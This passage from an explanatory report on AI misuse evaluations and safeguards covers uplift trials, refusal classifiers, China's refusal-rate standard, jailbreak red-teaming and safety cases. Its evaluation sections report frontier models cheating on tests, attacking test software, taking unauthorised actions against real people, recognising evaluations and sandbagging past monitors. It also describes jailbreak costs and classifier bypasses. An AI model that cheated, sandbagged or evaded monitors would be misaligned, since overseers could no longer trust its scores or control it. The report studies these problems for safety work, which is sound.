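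A more basic objection is that the trial tested the wrong people. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, since experts can already do the hands-on work that most of Active Site's volunteers failed at. METR's essay accepts that trials with experts are necessary but says they will be much harder to run, because experts are scarce, success at new research is hard to define in advance, and the work may be dangerous. Until someone runs such trials, the best evidence on uplift will be about novices, who are the least likely to succeed.

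### Mythos Preview and the two halves of a hack

For hacking, the evidence comes mostly from agent tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software, and said the model was a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats the two skills separately because an attacker needs both and a model can be better at one than the other.

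Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into a single index of how well models exploit known flaws, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

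The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme had put up to $100 million of free use into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily inspected software that other AI tools had already scanned.

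Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. For misuse policy, the more important limitation is that the index compares a model with earlier models. It can't show how much more a criminal gang would steal with Mythos Preview than with the tools it already has, and there is no trial like the Active Site one for hackers.

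### When a test understates or overstates a model

Weak elicitation is probably the most common source of error. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model may read and write on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a cap can understate a model's ability. AISI estimated the longest hacking task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that the best models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

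The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low cap cuts off the tasks that matter most for serious misuse. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, showed that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI now tests at several budgets and reports a curve instead of a single score. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough where extra spending barely changes it, but not where extra spending improves it a lot. On a set of medical questions that AISI tried, more tokens made no difference.

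A developer could fairly object that few ordinary scam gangs will spend so much on a single task. The objection doesn't hold for states, however, and the price of a given number of tokens tends to fall.

Refusals cause a similar error. The LessWrong review *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's warning that biology test scores can understate the abilities of a model trained to refuse some of the questions, and suggests that adjustments for refusals may have produced some of Astra's apparent gains. Testing helpful-only versions largely avoids the problem. Trials with people can also understate a model's abilities, because participants may not get as much out of the model as it can give. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them.

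Stronger elicitation is itself risky, so evaluators who want to measure the worst a model can do now need a test environment that can contain it. In July 2026 AISI tested models with open internet access and the developers' hacking classifiers switched off, to match what a capable attacker could do. During the test, agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

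A score can also be too high because the model cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, though evaluators may want to know about the skill it used to cheat.

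AISI addresses both kinds of error by reading the records of what a model did. It points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model lacked a skill or ran into a bug. For published results, staff check by hand that no model cheated, and an automated monitor helps with the volume. Asking models about their behaviour can't replace these checks, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The checking is slow, which is awkward when developers want an answer before a release date.

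### Tests that current models outgrow

A test loses most of its value when every good model passes it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a version of Claude Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations in 2026. This result establishes a minimum for the model's ability but not a maximum. The highest achievable score on a test may also be lower than it looks. One test uses a set of 898 software flaws, but its designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them permit the required kind of attack, so a model that scores 65% may have done everything possible.

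Evaluators respond by building harder tests, as AISI has done repeatedly since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI could see the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 only because other researchers had just released harder tests. Where no harder test exists, the developer has to interpret an uninformative result. For example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. That classification is reasonable, but Anthropic still lacks a test that could show the model is below the threshold.

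Even sound test results go out of date. Four new frontier models appeared while Active Site's trial was running. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the task on which their participants got the worst advice. A released model can also become more useful without any change to its weights, as outsiders build better scaffolds for it. Anthropic's virology trial suggests how fast the help improves. According to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the company's published results, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, against 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

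METR's essay proposes running a large trial about every six months and using cheap tests for the releases in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. The essay concedes that this works only if the developer can reverse its decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights would therefore need the trial before release. The essay also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers probably take months to develop.

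### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with a real user. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In April 2026 AISI described a test in which it placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

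For misuse policy, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that hid its skill at hacking might be released without the safeguards a true score would have triggered, and then help a criminal hack. AISI found that models could sandbag when researchers told them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra, under similar instructions, could underperform without its monitors detecting it. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which those monitors read.

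Developers reply that a model's ability to sandbag does not mean it is inclined to. In December 2025 AISI knew of no case in which a model had sandbagged spontaneously, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found none either. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model look for sandbagging and refusals in a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this method relies on the model sometimes revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, and expects it to fail when it matters most.

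The objection has some merit, because the alternatives are still immature. AISI has tried classifiers that detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity rather than its output. They worked well on small models, but their accuracy fell on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. Monitors that read the model's output also had trouble there, partly because they could not reliably distinguish a deliberate failure from a genuine mistake.

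## Setting limits on what a model will do

If tests show that a model could help with serious harm, its developer can still release it but restrict what customers may do with it, what it will answer and how capable its answers are.

### From contract to classifier

A usage policy is a contract, so it can forbid things that no program could detect from the text, such as mailing an ordinary-looking invoice to someone who owes nothing. It can also vary by customer. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, Anthropic's policy has an addendum adapted for military and intelligence use. But a contract can't stop a scam gang from accepting the terms and then breaking them, and the developer can act only if it notices the breach.

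Some AI companies also publish a statement of how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its statement a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. These documents cover, among other things, what the model should refuse and whose instructions take priority when a user and an application's developer want different things. The company uses the document to guide training. Outsiders can use it to check whether a behaviour, such as refusing to explain how a common poison works, is intended or a fault. However, the model may not always behave as the document describes.

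In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and labels the kind of answer it wants for each. Further training on these examples makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful requests and fully answer the rest. The model has to generalise to requests it has never seen, and it makes mistakes in both directions. It may decline to write a murder scene for a novelist, or answer a dangerous question that is worded in an unfamiliar way.

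Classifiers are separate programs, so a developer can retrain one without changing the main model. A classifier typically scores each text and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A check on requests can act before the model writes anything, while a check on answers can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

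### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

A developer can have a less capable model answer a blocked request instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers trained to detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers those requests instead, and the user sees a notice.

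This design is based on marginal risk. The public could already use Opus 4.8, so a criminal whose request goes to that model gets no more help than before. An honest user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference is small for a simple question but can be large for a difficult research problem, where a scientist would want the stronger model.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for security flaws. The margin extends the block slightly further, to work that is very unlikely to be dangerous. Someone who finds a minor way past the classifiers may then reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic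 made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Hand-offs mostly affect honest users. Anthropic's early data showed hand-offs in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the figure were exactly 5% and one session in 1,000 involved misuse, a million sessions would produce 50,000 hand-offs, of which at most 1,000 could involve misuse. At least 98% of the hand-offs would therefore affect people who had done nothing wrong. The real rate of misuse is unknown, but the result would be similar for any rate that low.

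Anthropic has since tightened some safeguards and loosened others. In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. In August, it narrowed the biology safeguards, which cut biology-related hand-offs by about 85% in its tests and helped people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

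Users can also end up paying for harmless requests that classifiers block by mistake. Anthropic charges for some requests, including biology requests, that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and limits the charges to the categories where it says false alarms are rarest.

At launch, one of the limits was hidden. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the safeguards altered Fable 5's answers to suspected distillation requests without notice, and Fortune (2026) describes a covert limit on using the model for AI research. Researchers objected that secretly weakened answers could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and switched to visible hand-offs, although a visible safeguard is easier for an attacker to probe and may cause more false alarms while the classifiers improve. The researchers had the stronger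 argument, because an evaluator who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened the answers will publish a score that is too low, and others may rely on that score when judging how dangerous the model is.

### China's refusal rates

Anthropic chose its own margin, but the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) includes numbers for how often a model should refuse. This national standard for generative AI services took effect on November 1, 2025. Under its main text, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others.

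An appendix sets out a test for this. It calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The evaluators draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The questions a model is expected to answer must also cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss them at all. The provider of a specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to the model's field, but the model must then refuse questions about them.

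A model that refuses 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones meets both limits. The table shows how it would handle a million requests of each kind, and a million requests of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

| Requests | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million of each kind | 960,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 960,000 |
| One million in all, 1,000 of them harmful | 960 | 40 | 39,960 | 959,040 |

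With equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, the two kinds of mistake are equally common. In the more realistic mix, the model turns away about 42 harmless requests for every harmful one, although its error rates have not changed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 40 harmful answers contain. Forty scam letters would do limited damage, but one set of workable instructions for a nerve agent could lead to many deaths.

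A sample of 300 questions is also small for telling a good model from a slightly worse one. A model passes the refusal half of the test if it wrongly answers no more than 15 of the 300. A model with a true refusal rate of 96% would pass that half about 85% of the time, and if it also wrongly refused 4% of harmless questions, it would pass both halves only about 72% of the time. A model with a true refusal rate of 93%, below the required 95%, would still pass the refusal half about one time in ten. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error, but it would not correct for unrepresentative questions. A provider that writes its own question bank can fill it with requests that its model already refuses.

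The standard serves aims beyond preventing misuse. Its list of 31 risks starts with incitement to subvert state power and includes harm to the national image, discrimination and breaches of business ethics. The list does not include fraud, hacking or weapons by name, although some broader entries could cover them. Another government could adopt the two-sided test without this list.

It is unclear how legally binding these numbers are. The "T" in the standard's code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, a recommended standard becomes binding in practice once regulators refer to it when enforcing their rules. The refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that published an English translation, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely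 and replace their models quickly.

### When a perfect guard is possible

China's test tolerates some mistakes, but a legislator might prefer a rule that allows none, such as a ban on ever producing malicious code. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when a program can enforce such a rule.

In one formal model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output, then blocks the output or lets it pass. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and no others. When the language model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes with the right answer about whether the text breaks the policy.

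If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, a perfect guard can run it. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. They can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. They then give the prompt and the text to the guard, and the guard's output is the answer. A perfect guard therefore provides an algorithm that decides the policy, so no perfect guard can exist where there is no such algorithm.

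Many rules about what software does are undecidable. A ban on programs that ever delete a user's files is one example. Someone could write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation ends. To classify this program correctly, a guard must determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

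Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, so no finite list of exceptions can correct them all. If it made only finitely many, its designer could list them and make the guard perfect, which is impossible. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate, although there is no general method for finding such guards. Real products also limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if only as an extremely long list of which answers to block. The theorem therefore doesn't show that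 existing classifiers are bad, and it can't justify banning a model.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, so a program can enforce it perfectly, but a fraudster will use other phrases. A rule based on what a text means or causes is closer to what legislators want, but a program that inspects outputs may be unable to enforce it perfectly. Amer and colleagues recommend that such a rule state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use to which it applies and the adversary it assumes. China's standard sets an error rate and uses question banks in place of a pattern of use, but its refusal test doesn't specify an adversary.

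The missing adversary matters because an attacker can search for the cases that a guard gets wrong. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, who gets a harmful answer 4% of the time and causes a loss of $10,000 each time he does. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.04 × $10,000, or $0.40 per request, which is $400,000 over a million requests. If he learns to phrase his requests so that half of them succeed, the loss rises to $5 million. The guard's average error rate would hardly change, because he makes so few of the requests.

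Perfect enforcement is more realistic for actions than for text. A company could forbid an AI agent to send payments without approval and put a monitor between the agent and the bank. The monitor only has to recognise an unapproved payment and stop it, without predicting what the agent will do. This works if someone has specified the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can see and stop them all. It doesn't work for harmful text, such as a convincing scam letter to a pensioner.

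### Harmless requests refused, harmful ones answered

Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, can make people less safe. Amer and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a security tool that leaves out an unfamiliar method needed to recognise a flaw. The harm is hard to measure because users rarely find out what the full answer would have contained.

Over-refusal often happens because a classifier reacts to the subject of a request, as when Fable 5's biology safeguards caught questions about laboratory results. Models can also fail to refuse a harmful request when it resembles routine technical work. The case study *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) found many examples of this by giving the public version of ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance, without trying to get past its safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them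 (60%).

The results varied by type of request. ChatGPT helped with six of seven requests to plan surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, and with all four that combined several kinds of surveillance. It helped with only four of 11 requests about disinformation or censorship and two of seven about automated surveillance systems. These groups are small, but the pattern is plausible because a request for political disinformation is easier to recognise as harmful than a request to design a camera network, which resembles an ordinary engineering task.

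ChatGPT answered some requests that looked harmful, including one for the specifications of a covert listening network in an apartment. This suggests a gap in the model's training, since the word "covert" signals that the people under surveillance haven't agreed to it. The harder cases involve systems with many legitimate uses. Facial recognition can unlock a phone or track a dissident, and techniques for researching a person online serve both journalists and stalkers. Hussain associates harm with monitoring without consent, political targets and automatic penalties. A model could check for these and ask the user about them, though the user could lie.

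A model can also appear to refuse a request and then answer it. In one case ChatGPT said it could not help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described the data and methods that a system for doing so would use. A test that counted apologies as refusals would have scored this as a success. Hussain therefore recommends checking what an answer contains, even when it begins with a refusal.

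The 60% figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error against ChatGPT, ran each one only once before any retry, and relied on one person to score the answers. Two AI models also scored the answers to all 110 prompts, including 55 designed to get past safeguards, and agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, so the scoring seems fairly consistent. Hussain argues that a chatbot adds risk mainly by gathering scattered information and adapting it to the user's needs. That is plausible, especially for an agency or stalker with little technical skill, but the study did not compare the answers with what a web search would find, which is the only way to show how much difference the chatbot makes.

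### Who should write the limits

In the United States, developers currently write most of the limits on language models. They know their models best and can change a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did twice in the summer of 2026. But they have commercial interests. A limit on distillation, for example, helps keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and also protects the developer from competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive determined how broad the limit is.

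Legislators have a better claim than companies to decide what the public may do, and their rules can bind every developer. But they are slower, and a government that can require refusals can also suppress criticism, as the political entries in China's standard show. The American state laws on frontier models avoid this danger by requiring disclosure and incident reports without prescribing refusal rates, so companies still decide what their models will refuse.

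Customers know the most about their own circumstances. A hospital, for example, can judge better than a software company whether a toxicology question is appropriate. But a customer can also plan the misuse itself, and the people it harms have no say in its contract. This problem is especially serious when the customer is a government, because a government may also control the police and the army.

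### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over military use brought these claims into conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26.

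The government did more than end the negotiations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the department relied on two statutes. The dispute therefore went to two courts.

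The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The company accepts that the department may stop using Claude and find a supplier with different terms, but it objects to being punished for insisting on its own terms.

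The government's supporters argue that a military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two appeal judges raised a related worry at the hearing. Judge Katsas said the model might not work as the government wants, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

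The courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the other statute. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk. Judge Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

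On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology industry association, also warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

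Anthropic's claim to technical expertise is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable enough to select targets on its own. Reliability matters less to the case against mass surveillance, since a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more effective. That case is about civil liberties, on which a software company has no special authority. The government's argument about uncertainty is a better reason to choose another supplier than to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

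Other suppliers have sought limits on military use. Hussain describes a February 2026 agreement in which OpenAI tried to rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting through contract terms and by keeping its models in the cloud. But such agreements protect the public only as long as both parties keep to them, and the next supplier may accept fewer restrictions. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply whichever model the department bought, and a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer permit such surveillance.

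## Testing whether the limits hold

A model's limits protect people only if they hold when someone tries to get round them. Developers and outside testers therefore red-team the safeguards, looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of making a model answer requests that its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a subject. It could help a novice with every step of building a weapon, whereas a single answer would rarely be enough.

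### Planning a test

A useful test starts with a claim specific enough to refute. For example, a developer could claim that a novice with less than $30,000 would need at least 100 hours to get detailed help with making a nerve agent. A tester can try to refute this because it specifies the attacker's skill and budget, the harm and the effort required, whereas "our safeguards are strong" is too vague to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same budget in its definition of a novice and builds on a five-step process that AISI published in February 2025.

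The developer then recruits a red team and gives it at least the resources the attacker would have, including information about the safeguards and money to buy jailbreaks. The team tries to get useful answers to a list of harmful requests. Graders compare each answer with what the same model would give without safeguards, because an attack can get past a filter and still produce a poor answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying the team well for success and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the company.

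After the test, the developer corrects the weaknesses and tests again. Repeating the old attacks shows whether the corrections stop them, but not whether slightly different attacks would succeed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed set of tests from an attacking program whose output it had not used in training.

Sometimes nobody outside the company completes the second test. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying whether the fixes in the final version worked.

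The developer should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, such as a universal jailbreak appearing on a public forum, a new red team succeeding in half the time, or a substantial change to the model. Otherwise, it can keep citing test results that no longer apply to its product.

### How long experts take

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but some had become much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one model to give answers about biological misuse. Getting such answers from a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects a novice would need far longer.

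This comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In AISI's data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and AISI attributes most of the rest to the effort developers put into defences. A company with weak safeguards could therefore probably improve them without waiting for a scientific advance.

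In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much it costs to break the safeguards of four leading models, which it tested in July under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Attackers can choose whichever suitable model is cheapest to break, so one company's strong safeguards do little if a rival's similar model is easy to break. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already use.

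Safeguards against using models for hacking could still be broken in 2026, despite extensive testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of about 80 years of computing on one A100 chip. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's account. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

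OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a company's own tests can't show how long a skilled outsider would need to find a new attack.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, other people may need much less skill to use it. Even so, AISI argues that imperfect safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse and give others time to prepare.

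### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, in which researchers invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report looked like a success until the researchers found a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Real attackers could exploit such an error too, so a test should cover the whole product.

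The version in that trial was unsuitable for everyday use because it refused too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours often quoted alongside these figures come from the trial of the earlier version.

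*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems using eight weapons questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got a model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
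| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, costly second check | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version saves money by using the model's internal activity for the first check and sending only about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. They took 30 hours to find the one high-risk jailbreak, and no attack answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged about 500 requests per million. Its cost of 3.5 is relative to the older classifiers, not a percentage added to the cost of running the model.

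The savings are large and clear, but there is weaker evidence that the production version is harder to break. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. Even if attempts were independent, a system with that rate would have had one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The results also can't show whether the production version is more robust than the two intermediate systems.

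The choice of red team can matter more than the number of attempts. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system whose first check uses little compute and whose second uses more. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

A developer still has to decide whether 30 hours of protection is enough to release a model. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating the expected harm from the red team's results and using that estimate in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, a definition that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Some safety cases are based on the claim that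 a model lacks a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues instead assume that the model has the ability and argue that the safeguards make it safe enough to release.

Their main claim is that the model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured in deaths or money per year. To support it, the developer must show that the only serious danger comes from novices following one particular route to harm, that the safeguards keep this danger below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The middle part requires a calculation:

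1. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed without the model.
2. Capability evaluations show how much an unguarded model would improve their chances.
3. The red team records how long it takes to get each harmful request answered. A separate team measures the time lost to account bans, because constant bans would disrupt the main test.
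4. The developer adds this lost time to the novices' schedule and recalculates their chances.

The expected harm is then:

attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average takes account of how long different people persist. To find the chance of success with safeguards, Clymer and colleagues use the equation

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading them. In other words, the safeguards delay an attacker, who eventually gets the same help.

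Suppose ten novices try each year. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90, and safeguards add two days of delay to each day of progress. Ninety days of work with a guarded model therefore produces as much progress as 30 days with an unguarded one. The chances of success below are invented.

| Situation | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
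| Unguarded model | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Guarded model | 0.3% | 2% | 1.15% |

Ten attempts a year would produce, on average, 0.055 successes without the model, 0.5 with the unguarded model and 0.115 with the guarded one. If each success did $1 billion of harm, the unguarded model would add $445 million of expected harm a year and the guarded one $60 million. A developer that limited added expected harm to $100 million a year could release only the guarded model.

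Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release. If the estimated risk were about to exceed the limit, the developer would have one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk above the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on their example numbers.

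### The weakest assumptions

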